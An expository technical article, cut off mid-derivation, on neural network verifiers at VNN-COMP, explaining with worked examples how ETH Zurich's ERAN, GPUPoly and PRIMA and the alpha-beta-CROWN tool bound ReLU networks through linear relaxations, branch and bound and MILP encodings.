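# ETH Zurich's neural network verifiers at VNN-COMP and the rise of alpha-beta-CROWN

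## What does a neural network verifier prove, and how?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest for verifiers, programs that try to prove that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region, not only for the inputs someone tested. It began in 2020, when there were so many verifiers that practitioners could hardly tell which one to use, according to Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab (Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems) entered a verifier called ERAN in the first two editions and then a new one, MN-BaB, which came second in 2022. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, UCLA, Illinois and other US universities built alpha-beta-CROWN, which runs mainly on graphics processors (GPUs).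 It won in 2021 and 2022, and a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won with it in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### The verification problem

A single task in the competition, an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property has two parts: a region φ of allowed inputs and a set ψ of acceptable outputs. Writing N for the function that the network computes, the verifier has to settle whether

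for every x in φ, N(x) lies in ψ.

The right verdict is "holds" if the statement is true and "violated" if some input in φ produces an output outside ψ. Such an input is a counterexample. Competition files specify the conditions for a counterexample, so the tools output "unsat" (no counterexample exists) when the property holds and "sat" when it is violated.

The most common property is the robustness of an image classifier. The network takes an image x and computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The region φ contains every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount ε. The set ψ contains every output in which the correct class t has the highest score. For each wrong class i, the margin is the score of t minus the score of i. The property holds exactly when the smallest margin over φ is positive for every i. *SoK* (Li, Xie and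 Li, 2020), a survey of the field, treats verification as an optimisation problem in this way, as do most of the tools in the competition. To prove the property, a verifier only needs a guaranteed positive lower bound on the smallest margin for each i.

Other properties have the same form. ACAS Xu is a family of small networks that recommend manoeuvres to an aircraft when another comes near. One desirable property is that the network rates neither "strong left" nor "strong right" as the worst option when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

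Testing cannot deliver such a proof because there are too many possible inputs. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and allowing just two values for each already gives 2^784 images. Adversarial attacks narrow the search by changing the image step by step in whatever direction shrinks the margin. If an attack finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input, but a failed attack proves nothing because it may have missed one. Verifiers therefore usually combine an attack, which can only establish "violated", with a bounding method, which can establish "holds".

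### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never reports "holds" for a property that is false. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, reaches a definite verdict on every instance of the kind it supports. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but it may return "unknown" however long it runs. "Unknown" means that either the property is false, or it is true but the verifier's bounds are too loose to show it.

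Papers differ in how they use "sound" and "complete". In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a solver that returns "violated" for a property that holds can still be sound, but it is incomplete. By contrast, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. The difference has little effect on VNN-COMP, because a tool that reports "violated" must supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it.

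A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every instance eventually, but competition instances have deadlines, and a complete verifier that runs out of time proves no more than an incomplete one that gives up. Soundness also has a practical limit. The mathematics usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so an algorithm that is sound on paper may not be sound when it runs on a GPU. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that complete methods often rely on sophisticated solvers whose heuristics may break soundness. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a point very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of how the network runs.

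### Relaxing one neuron

Most networks in the competition alternate between affine steps and ReLU steps. In an affine step, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. A ReLU step then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each sum. Affine steps are easy to reason about, and all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

Suppose a verifier knows that the input z of a ReLU stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u for all network inputs in the region. If u is at most 0, the output h is always 0. If l is at least 0, h always equals z. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves like an affine function. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, because its graph bends at 0, between l and u, where it changes from flat to rising.

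A relaxation replaces this bent line with a simpler set that contains it. The smallest convex set that does so is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) traces this triangle relaxation to a 2017 paper by Ehlers. The relaxation is sound because the triangle contains all of the real neuron's behaviours, so anything true of every point in the triangle is true of the neuron. The triangle also contains behaviours the neuron does not have, which makes the analysis pessimistic. Its area is −l·u/2, so loose bounds on z produce a large triangle and a weak result further on.

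Relaxing every unstable ReLU turns the whole problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. But the triangle at each neuron needs its own bounds l and u, and finding the best ones requires solving more linear programs for each neuron. Since practical networks can have millions of neurons, linear bound propagation is used as a substitute that takes less computation.

### Linear bound propagation

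The method keeps the triangle's upper edge and uses a single lower bound, h ≥ a·z, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Each neuron's output then lies between two straight lines, so the bounds for one neuron can be substituted into those for another.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the procedure. Let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2), y = h1 + h2.

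Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) begin the worked example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* with these layers. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 2.5.

1. Bound the inputs of the ReLUs. Both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable.
2. Draw the upper lines. With l = −2 and u = 2, they are h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1.
3. Substitute backwards. Putting both lines into y gives y ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 2. Replacing z1 and z2 with their definitions makes x2 cancel, which leaves y ≤ x1 + 2.
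4. Take the worst input. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

Plain interval arithmetic, which tracks only each neuron's minimum and maximum, would have added the separate maxima of h1 and h2 to get 4. Substituting all the way back to the inputs gives a tighter bound because it accounts for the fact that increasing x2 raises z1 and lowers z2 by the same amount.

In step 3 both neurons entered y with a positive weight, so the upper bound on y used their upper lines. For a neuron with a negative weight, an upper bound uses the lower line instead. For example, an upper bound on h1 − h2 uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2. If that lower line is h2 ≥ 0, the bound is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is at most 2.

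For deeper networks, the verifier repeats this process from the first layer to the last, substituting back to the input at each layer to obtain l and u for the next set of ReLUs. The last substitution leaves a linear function of the input. A closed formula gives its extreme value over the region, so the method needs no optimisation software. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) report that the amount of computation grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons each. They also report a guaranteed bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well.

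That paper introduced CROWN, and its first author, Huan Zhang, went on to help lead the alpha-beta-CROWN team. The paper by Singh and colleagues, which came out within about two months of it, introduced DeepPoly, which became a core part of ERAN. CROWN grew out of machine-learning research on adversarial examples, while DeepPoly came from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing ordinary software by tracking sets of possible values instead of single ones. The two methods nevertheless produce the same bounds. The alpha-beta-CROWN team described them as concurrent and "mathematically equivalent" in its entry for the 2022 competition, which Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) reproduce in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. The rival Zurich and American tools are thus extensions of the same algorithm.

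The two papers even use nearly the same rule for choosing the lower line. Both pick whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which means slope 1 when u is larger than −l and slope 0 when it is smaller. Singh and colleagues keep a single lower line because, with two, an expression with p positive weights would have 2^p candidate bounds. To measure the benefit of choosing the slope freely, Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that forces the lower line to run parallel to the upper one. On big ReLU networks, CROWN certified perturbations 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did.

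The published rules differ only on a tie, where DeepPoly uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. Both neurons in the small network above are ties. The upper bound on y is 3 with either choice, but the lower bound is 0 with slopes of 0 and −2 with slopes of 1. Choosing the smallest area is evidently a rule of thumb that does not guarantee the best bound, and alpha-beta-CROWN later optimised the slopes.

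### Where the bound falls short

The bound of 3 is too loose to prove the property y ≤ 2.5, even though the property is true. If both ReLUs are active, y equals z1 + z2, which is 2·x1 and therefore at most 2. If only one is active, y equals z1 or z2 alone, which is also at most 2. The true maximum is 2, but an incomplete verifier that stops at linear bound propagation has to return "unknown".

The gap appears at the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where z1 and z2 both equal 1. Both neurons actually output 1 there, but the relaxation lets each output rise to 1.5. Using the full triangles, including the lower edge that linear bound propagation drops, still gives an upper bound of 3 on y, because that bound does not depend on the lower edge. No relaxation that treats the neurons one at a time can do better, since each triangle is already the smallest convex set containing its neuron's possible input-output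 pairs.

Salman and colleagues measured how much this limit matters on real networks. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that single-neuron relaxations can give, for networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. These bounds were only slightly better than those of a fast existing method. The smallest perturbation that let an attack fool the network was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest perturbation the fast method could rule out. For perturbations in between, neither attack nor relaxation gives an answer. The result made further work on single-neuron bounds unpromising and left two main alternatives. One is to use multi-neuron constraints, inequalities that involve several neurons at once, which Singh, Ganvir and colleagues developed at ETH in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*.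 The other is to split the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

A ReLU is hard to bound only while its phase is undecided. If z1 is at most 0, h1 is exactly 0, and if z1 is at least 0, h1 is exactly z1. These two cases cover every input, and neither needs a triangle. Branch and bound first computes a bound for the whole problem. If that bound does not settle the property, it picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem for each phase, and bounds both. It closes any subproblem whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. The search ends when no subproblem remains open, which proves the property, or when it finds a concrete input that violates it.

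Applied to the small network, the procedure runs as follows.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

When z1 is at most 0, only h2 contributes to y, and its upper line gives a bound of 2, so this case needs no further split. When z1 is at least 0, the relaxation of h2 is still too loose and the bound stays at 3, so the verifier must also split on z2. Both resulting cases give a bound of 2. Every input falls into one of these three cases, so the verifier has proved y ≤ 2, which is stronger than y ≤ 2.5 and is the tightest possible bound.

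*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several earlier verifiers from different research communities were all forms of branch and bound. It also proposed splitting the input region instead of the ReLUs. On the small network, halving the range of x1 lowers the bound from 3 to 8/3, and halving the piece next to x1 = 1 lowers it to 12/5. That is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5, but further halving of x1 brings the bound closer to 2 without ever reaching it. The follow-up paper, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs, such as a controller that takes a handful of sensor values. Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and for them splitting ReLUs is far more efficient, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*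 (2022), the paper behind MN-BaB.

Splitting on ReLUs can make a verifier complete. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed phase, the network is a single affine function on a region with flat sides, and a linear program finds its maximum exactly. The proofs of the cases in the table used the inequalities z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0 only to fix the form of the ReLU. That is rarely enough for larger networks, where a bounding method that otherwise ignores the inequalities may consider inputs outside the case and so fail to prove it. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to multipliers that bring the inequalities into linear bound propagation.

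### Why the cases multiply

Each split can double the number of open subproblems. *Learning to Split* (2025) states that a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of phases. The small network has four, but branch and bound needed only three cases because one branch closed early. On a real network, the number of cases depends almost entirely on such early closures. Stable neurons need no split, tight bounds close branches near the top of the tree, and a good choice of which neuron to split settles more of the problem. These savings do not remove the worst case. Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, could take several hours on one example for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons, for which 2^N has 91 digits.

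Complexity theory gives reasons to expect that no fast verifier will do well on every network, though one can do well on the networks people actually build. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always ran in time polynomial in the size of the network would also solve a vast class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Approximate verification is hard too, since Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can always certify even a fixed fraction of the largest perturbation a network can withstand.

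### The exact encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is the other exact route. Here the verifier writes the whole network down as linear constraints plus some variables that may only take the values 0 and 1, and hands the result to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives the encoding of one unstable ReLU, with b as the 0-or-1 variable:

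h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b).

If b is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If b is 0, the first and third force h to equal 0. The constraints therefore describe the bent line exactly, without the looseness of the triangle, so the optimiser would return 2 for the small network.

The exponential growth remains, because each unstable neuron adds a 0-or-1 variable and the optimiser has to search over their combinations. If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints allow exactly the points of the triangle relaxation, and optimisers ordinarily start from this looser version before they branch. The bounds l and u are coefficients in the constraints, and *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) stresses that the strength of such a formulation depends heavily on them. Fast bounding methods can therefore support exact encodings as well as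 compete with them. In 2022 the alpha-beta-CROWN team used MILP on smaller networks, with bounds from its own propagation method as the coefficients, and MN-BaB could also switch to a full MILP encoding on some benchmarks (sets of related instances). Which networks MILP can handle depends on their training as well as their size. Salman and colleagues note that MILP verification is fast on networks whose training already made them easy to certify, and much slower on networks trained in the normal way.

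## How did ERAN tighten its bounds?

ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks) started from the linear bounds of DeepPoly and used extra computation to tighten them. Its 2021 entry had four main parts, according to the team's description in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, supplied the first bounds. PRIMA added multi-neuron constraints. The optimiser Gurobi recomputed the bounds of individual neurons, and a partial mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) encoding described some neurons exactly.

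### DeepPoly on a GPU

DeepPoly substitutes backwards from every neuron in every layer, which can take minutes per image on an ordinary processor. But the substitutions for neurons in the same layer are independent, so they can be done together. With each neuron's bound written as a row of coefficients, one step back through the network multiplies all the rows at once by the weights of the layer below.

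Much of this work is unnecessary when done by plain matrix multiplication, and *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to reduce it. The first applies to convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small window of the layer below. Most coefficients are then zero, and standard libraries that stored them all ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. At each step, GPUPoly works out which neurons a bound can involve and stores only their coefficients. The second is to stop early. Once a neuron's bounds show that it is stable, its ReLU is exact, and tightening the bounds on its input would change nothing. GPUPoly begins with fast interval arithmetic, drops the rows of neurons that are already stable, and checks again as it substitutes backwards. Its results are as precise as DeepPoly's.

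On an 88,000-neuron MNIST network with normal training, GPUPoly took a median of 266 milliseconds per image, compared with 271 seconds for DeepPoly on a 14-core processor. On a 230,000-neuron CIFAR-10 network whose training had made it easy to certify, the median was 4.54 milliseconds for GPUPoly and 309 seconds for DeepPoly.

The largest network in the experiments, ResNet34, had 967,000 neurons and classified 356 of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. GPUPoly proved 229 of these robust for ε = 8/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, with a median time of 34.5 milliseconds. That speed depended heavily on training for certification, which leaves few unstable neurons and lets GPUPoly stop early. ResNet18 is smaller, with 558,000 neurons, but GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds per image on the version with ordinary adversarial training, even though ε was only 1/500.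 It verified 648 of the 823 images that this version classified correctly.

### One constraint for two neurons

GPUPoly's bounds are exactly as loose as DeepPoly's. In the small network of the previous section, x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2), and y = h1 + h2. GPUPoly would still give an upper bound of 3 on y, although the true maximum is 2.

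The slack comes from treating z1 and z2 separately. Each ranges from −2 to 2, but they cannot both equal 2, because z1 + z2 is 2·x1, which is at most 2. Similarly, z1 − z2 is 2·x2. The possible pairs (z1, z2) fill only a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two axes cut this diamond into four triangles, and both ReLUs are affine within each triangle. A linear inequality therefore holds on the whole diamond if it holds at the corners of the triangles.

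| z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | 2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last column never exceeds 2, so 2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2 holds for every input. Rearranging gives

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2.

This proves y ≤ 2, the best possible bound, without branch and bound. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the single-neuron relaxation allowed both outputs to reach 1.5. The new constraint rules this out because their sum would be 3.

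Singh, Ganvir and colleagues used this inequality to introduce kPoly, ERAN's first multi-neuron method. kPoly takes a group of neurons and computes the convex hull of their possible inputs and outputs, which is the smallest convex set containing them. The inequality is one face of that hull. In their test on an MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, the box containing all possible outputs had a volume of 4.5·10^14 with single-neuron constraints, 5.1·10^7 with groups of two and 3.0·10^5 with groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so the total reduction amounts to making each output's range about eight times narrower.

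The small network is a favourable case because it has only one hidden layer and the group includes all its neurons. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), multi-neuron relaxations of general ReLU networks also have a convex barrier. They can become complete only with additional measures, such as adding specially designed ReLU neurons to the network or dividing the input region into parts.

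### How PRIMA builds its constraints

Exact convex hulls are slow to compute. kPoly's method took several minutes for a group of four ReLUs, so it could process only a few groups, most of which shared no neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) replaced the exact hull with a fast approximation and used the time saved to process many overlapping groups.

1. Choose the groups. In each layer, PRIMA sorts the unstable neurons by the size of their single-neuron relaxations and divides them into sets of, typically, 100. Within each set it picks groups of three, so that any two groups share at most one neuron.
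2. Bound each group's inputs. DeepPoly or GPUPoly bounds every combination of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. This gives 26 inequalities for three neurons. For z1 and z2 in the small network it gives eight, four of which describe the diamond.
3. Split the input region by the signs of the inputs, which gives up to eight pieces for three neurons. Every ReLU is affine within a piece, so its output needs no relaxation there.
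4. Join the pieces. PRIMA adds one output variable at a time and each time computes an approximate convex hull of neighbouring pieces, until one set of inequalities describes the whole group.
5. Solve one linear program. It contains the inequalities from all groups, the single-neuron triangles and the equations of the affine layers. For robustness, Gurobi minimises the margin. If the minimum is not positive, the solution may be a counterexample or an artefact of the relaxation, and running the network on it shows which.

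Step 3 distinguishes cases only within a group of neurons. A group of three has at most eight cases, however large the network is, whereas branch and bound may have to combine the cases of neurons throughout the network.

The approximate hull in step 4 can be too large but must not be too small. A convex shape with flat sides can be described by its corners or by inequalities, and exact hulls are slow to compute because they require converting one description into the other. PRIMA instead works with the dual of each shape, another shape in which corners and inequalities swap roles. Taking the convex hull of two shapes then becomes intersecting their duals. The inequalities of the intersection are the two lists combined, but its corners are hard to find. PRIMA keeps the known corners that lie inside the intersection and looks for new ones only along lines from those corners to corners outside.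 If it misses some, the dual shape is too small. Duality reverses containment, so the resulting hull is then too large, and every inequality in it is still valid for the real network.

The approximation is exact in up to three dimensions and loses little precision in slightly higher ones, which is why PRIMA adds the outputs one at a time. In the preprint of *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) compared it with exact hulls for groups of three neurons in a small MNIST network. The approximate hulls took on average 1/200 of the time to compute, were a few percent larger in volume, and had a quarter as many inequalities, which made the linear program easier to solve. With them, the verifier took an eighth of the total time and verified the same number of images.

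### Refining some neurons and encoding others exactly

The tightness of PRIMA's constraints depends on the bounds that go into step 2, so ERAN could also refine those bounds neuron by neuron. For each unstable neuron, Gurobi solves two optimisation problems to find the smallest and largest input z that the constraints on earlier layers allow. A narrower range shrinks the neuron's triangle and sometimes shows that the neuron is stable. In fully connected networks, PRIMA uses MILP for the second ReLU layer and linear programs for later ones, because MILP takes too long when it covers more layers.

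A partial MILP encoding gives some neurons the exact 0-or-1 description and leaves the rest relaxed. PRIMA applies it mainly to a convolutional network's last one or two layers, which tend to be narrow. Neither refinement nor partial encoding is guaranteed to help. In the small network, refinement changes nothing because −2 and 2 are already the exact limits of z1 and z2. Encoding only h1 exactly also leaves the upper bound on y at 3.

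Müller and colleagues tested combinations of these parts on a normally trained MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, using ε = 0.026. The network classified 99 of the first 100 test images correctly. Nine of those had known counterexamples, so at most 90 could be proved robust.

| Method | Images verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron triangles | 21 | 2.6 |
| Multi-neuron constraints | 28 | 16.6 |
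| Triangles and LP refinement | 27 | 24.2 |
| Multi-neuron constraints and LP refinement | 45 | 99.4 |
| Multi-neuron constraints, LP and MILP refinement | 54 | 115.2 |
| All of these and partial MILP | 60 | 189.2 |

Multi-neuron constraints alone added 7 images to the 21 and LP refinement alone added 6, but the two together added 24. They probably reinforce each other from layer to layer, because better constraints narrow the ranges of the next layer's neurons, which in turn produces better constraints there.

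### PRIMA against other verifiers

The main experiments covered the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The table shows results for five of the nine ReLU networks, with the average time per correctly classified image in brackets. The last column gives the number of images with no known counterexample, which is the most any verifier could prove robust.

| Network | Training | ε | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
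|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | normal | 0.026 | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 8×200 | normal | 0.015 | 506 (464 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | normal | 0.12 | 347 (477 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | adversarial | 2/255 | 459 (346 s) | 482 (128 s) | 550 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | for certification | 8/255 | 245 (91 s) | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

PRIMA verified more images than kPoly on all nine networks, but its proofs were still slow. On the first network, DeepPoly alone had verified 160 images in 0.3 seconds each, and PRIMA's 350 additional proofs took hundreds of times as long per image. Fully connected networks with normal training also remained difficult. On the 8×200 network, 299 images had neither a proof nor a known counterexample.

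The comparison with beta-CROWN, the method behind alpha-beta-CROWN, was much closer. Müller and colleagues ran it in incomplete mode on 100 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 2/255. On a network with 6,244 neurons, PRIMA verified 57 images in an average of 53 seconds, and beta-CROWN verified 43 in 209 seconds. On one with 16,634 neurons, beta-CROWN led by 46 to 43 and was slightly faster. In the 2021 preprint, beta-CROWN also led on two other CIFAR-10 networks, by 462 to 446 and 493 to 483. The 2022 version omits those results because the team could not run the public version of beta-CROWN on these networks without soundness problems. On this evidence, neither method was clearly stronger. PRIMA's weakness on large networks was the linear program, which Gurobi solved on the CPU, while beta-CROWN computed its bounds on the GPU.

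PRIMA also handled activation functions other than ReLU, such as the smooth S-shaped curves tanh and sigmoid. Computing an exact hull for a group of three such neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA needed 10 milliseconds. On one MNIST network with tanh neurons and ε = 0.006, PRIMA verified 61 of 97 images, compared with 38 for DeepPoly.

One experiment used DAVE, an Nvidia network design with 107,000 neurons that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The verifier computes a range certain to contain the predicted angle. In the 2021 preprint, the average range for ε = 2/255 was 19.6 degrees wide with GPUPoly and 16.5 degrees with PRIMA. The gain was smaller for ε = 1/255, where the worst-case steering error that the verifier could certify fell from 10.35 to 10.17 degrees on average, while the time per image rose from 1.6 to 130 seconds.

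### Complete and incomplete mode

In complete mode, ERAN produced a concrete counterexample if the property was false. In incomplete mode, it first looked for one with projected gradient descent (PGD), an adversarial attack. If the attack failed, ERAN tried to prove the property with abstractions that were increasingly precise but required more computation. PRIMA's version starts with GPUPoly or DeepPoly, then uses the linear program with multi-neuron constraints, and then refined bounds and partial MILP. ERAN can finish an easy instance at the first step, but it may go through every step on a hard one and still return "unknown".

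The team acknowledged two drawbacks of this design in its 2021 entry. ERAN used the same abstractions for every instance of a benchmark, although some instances are harder than others. It could therefore try all its methods and return "unknown" before the time limit, when a slower abstraction might have proved the property in the time left. Branch and bound does not have this problem, because it can use any remaining time to split further.

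The other drawback was that ERAN divided its work between two processors. GPUPoly ran on the GPU and Gurobi on the CPU, so both had to be fairly powerful, or one would hold up the other. In 2021 the organisers ran each tool on either a CPU machine or an equally priced GPU machine in Amazon's cloud. The alpha-beta-CROWN team said the GPU machine had a weak CPU, and ERAN's developers reported that the bottleneck occurred there.

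### Allowing for rounding

ERAN also accounted for rounding errors, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. The slides that accompany GPUPoly, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, give the example 2^−24 + 1 − 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, working from left to right produces 0, because 2^−24 + 1 rounds to 1, while subtracting 1 from 1 first produces 2^−24. The same network can therefore compute slightly different outputs on machines that add in different orders.

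GPUPoly accounts for floating-point rounding errors by replacing each coefficient in its bounds with an interval. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and widens every sum enough to cover any order of addition. The bounds then contain every output the network can produce under any rounding mode and order of operations. Researchers have built attacks that exploit verifiers without such precautions.

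Müller, Serre and colleagues say this kind of soundness takes twice the memory and more than twice the operations. According to ERAN's 2021 entry, it takes four times the operations. ERAN also used 64-bit numbers, which can be up to 16 times slower than 32-bit ones on some GPUs. Multiplying 4 by 16 gives 64, which matches the maximum slowdown that Bak and colleagues state relative to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

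ERAN was the only one of the twelve tools in 2021 listed as fully floating-point-sound, but the guarantee applied only "up to the LP solver". It covered proofs that GPUPoly completed alone, but harder instances that needed multi-neuron constraints, refined bounds or MILP still depended on Gurobi's arithmetic.

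## How does alpha-beta-CROWN turn a fast bound into a complete verifier?

ERAN used its extra computation to tighten each bound, with constraints that required a linear-programming (LP) solver. Alpha-beta-CROWN instead computes CROWN's fast linear bounds for a very large number of cases. Gradient ascent tunes two sets of numbers in these bounds: alpha, the slopes of the lower lines, and beta, the multipliers that account for the splits made by branch and bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) brought optimised slopes into complete verification, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added the multipliers.

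### Alpha: tuning the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly set the slope a of each lower line h ≥ a·z to either 0 or 1 by comparing areas, but the best slope between 0 and 1 depends on the property being verified.

Take the small network of the earlier sections, where x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2). Suppose the property is that h1 + h2 − x1 is never negative, which is true. Lower lines with slopes a1 and a2 give

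h1 + h2 − x1 ≥ a1·z1 + a2·z2 − x1 = (a1 + a2 − 1)·x1 + (a1 − a2)·x2.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the region is −|a1 + a2 − 1| − |a1 − a2|.

| a1 | a2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every combination of slopes 0 and 1 gives −1, so neither DeepPoly's rule nor CROWN's can prove the property, but setting both slopes to 1/2 proves it.

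Gradient ascent finds such slopes step by step. When both slopes are 0, the bound is −x1, which is lowest at x1 = 1. There, with x2 = 0, z1 and z2 both equal 1, so the gradient points towards larger slopes. Raising both slopes to 0.1 lifts the bound to −0.8, and further steps bring it closer to 0. If a step takes a slope outside [0, 1], the verifier moves it back to the nearest end. The verifier can stop at any time, because every slope in that range gives a sound bound. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the whole problem and at most 10 for each later batch of cases.

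### Why the result can beat a linear program

If the bounds l and u on every ReLU's input are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over the triangle relaxations. In a network with several hidden layers, optimised slopes can give a tighter bound, because l and u in the later layers depend on slopes in the earlier ones.

Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives v = h1 + h2 − x1, which is possible if the network has connections that skip a layer. With slopes of 0 or 1 in the first layer, the computed range of v is −1 to 2. The neuron is therefore treated as unstable, and its triangle relaxation allows an output of 2/3 at v = 0, where the real output is 0. With slopes of 1/2, the lower bound on v rises to 0, so the neuron is stable and its ReLU needs no relaxation.

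A linear program that starts with l = −1 keeps the loose triangle. It cannot treat l and u as variables, because the triangle's upper edge, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), would no longer be linear. ERAN refined l and u separately, which takes two more optimisation problems per neuron. Gradient ascent can instead adjust the slopes used to compute these intermediate bounds together with those used to compute the final bound.

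This joint problem is large because each intermediate neuron can have its own slopes for all the layers below it, giving on the order of L²d² parameters for L layers of d neurons. Wang and colleagues reduce this to the order of L²d by letting neurons in the same layer share slopes. The problem is also non-convex, so gradient ascent may miss the best values, but any bound it reaches is valid.

Their tests on 200 images show how much this helps before any splitting. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, a linear program with CROWN's intermediate bounds verified 3.5 percent of the images and took 22 seconds per image. Jointly optimised slopes verified 14 percent in 2.7 seconds per image. A linear program with the optimised intermediate bounds also verified 14 percent, but took 40 seconds. On six CIFAR-10 networks, optimised slopes verified at most one percentage point more images than the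 first linear program, but took less than 6 seconds per image instead of about two minutes or more. Optimising the slopes still relaxes neurons one at a time, so the limit that Salman and colleagues measured still applies, and proving more requires branch and bound.

### Beta: using the split constraints

Plain bound propagation uses the inequality that defines a case only to fix the form of the split ReLU. Consider the case z1 ≤ 0 in the small network, and an upper bound on h1 + h2 + x2. Here h1 is 0 and the upper line for h2 is 0.5·z2 + 1, so

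h1 + h2 + x2 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1.

The maximum over the whole region is 2, at x1 = x2 = 1. But z1 equals 2 at that input, so the input is outside the case. The true maximum in the case is 1.

To bring the constraint back, choose any number β ≥ 0 and add −β·z1 to the right-hand side. Within the case this term is never negative, so the upper bound remains valid:

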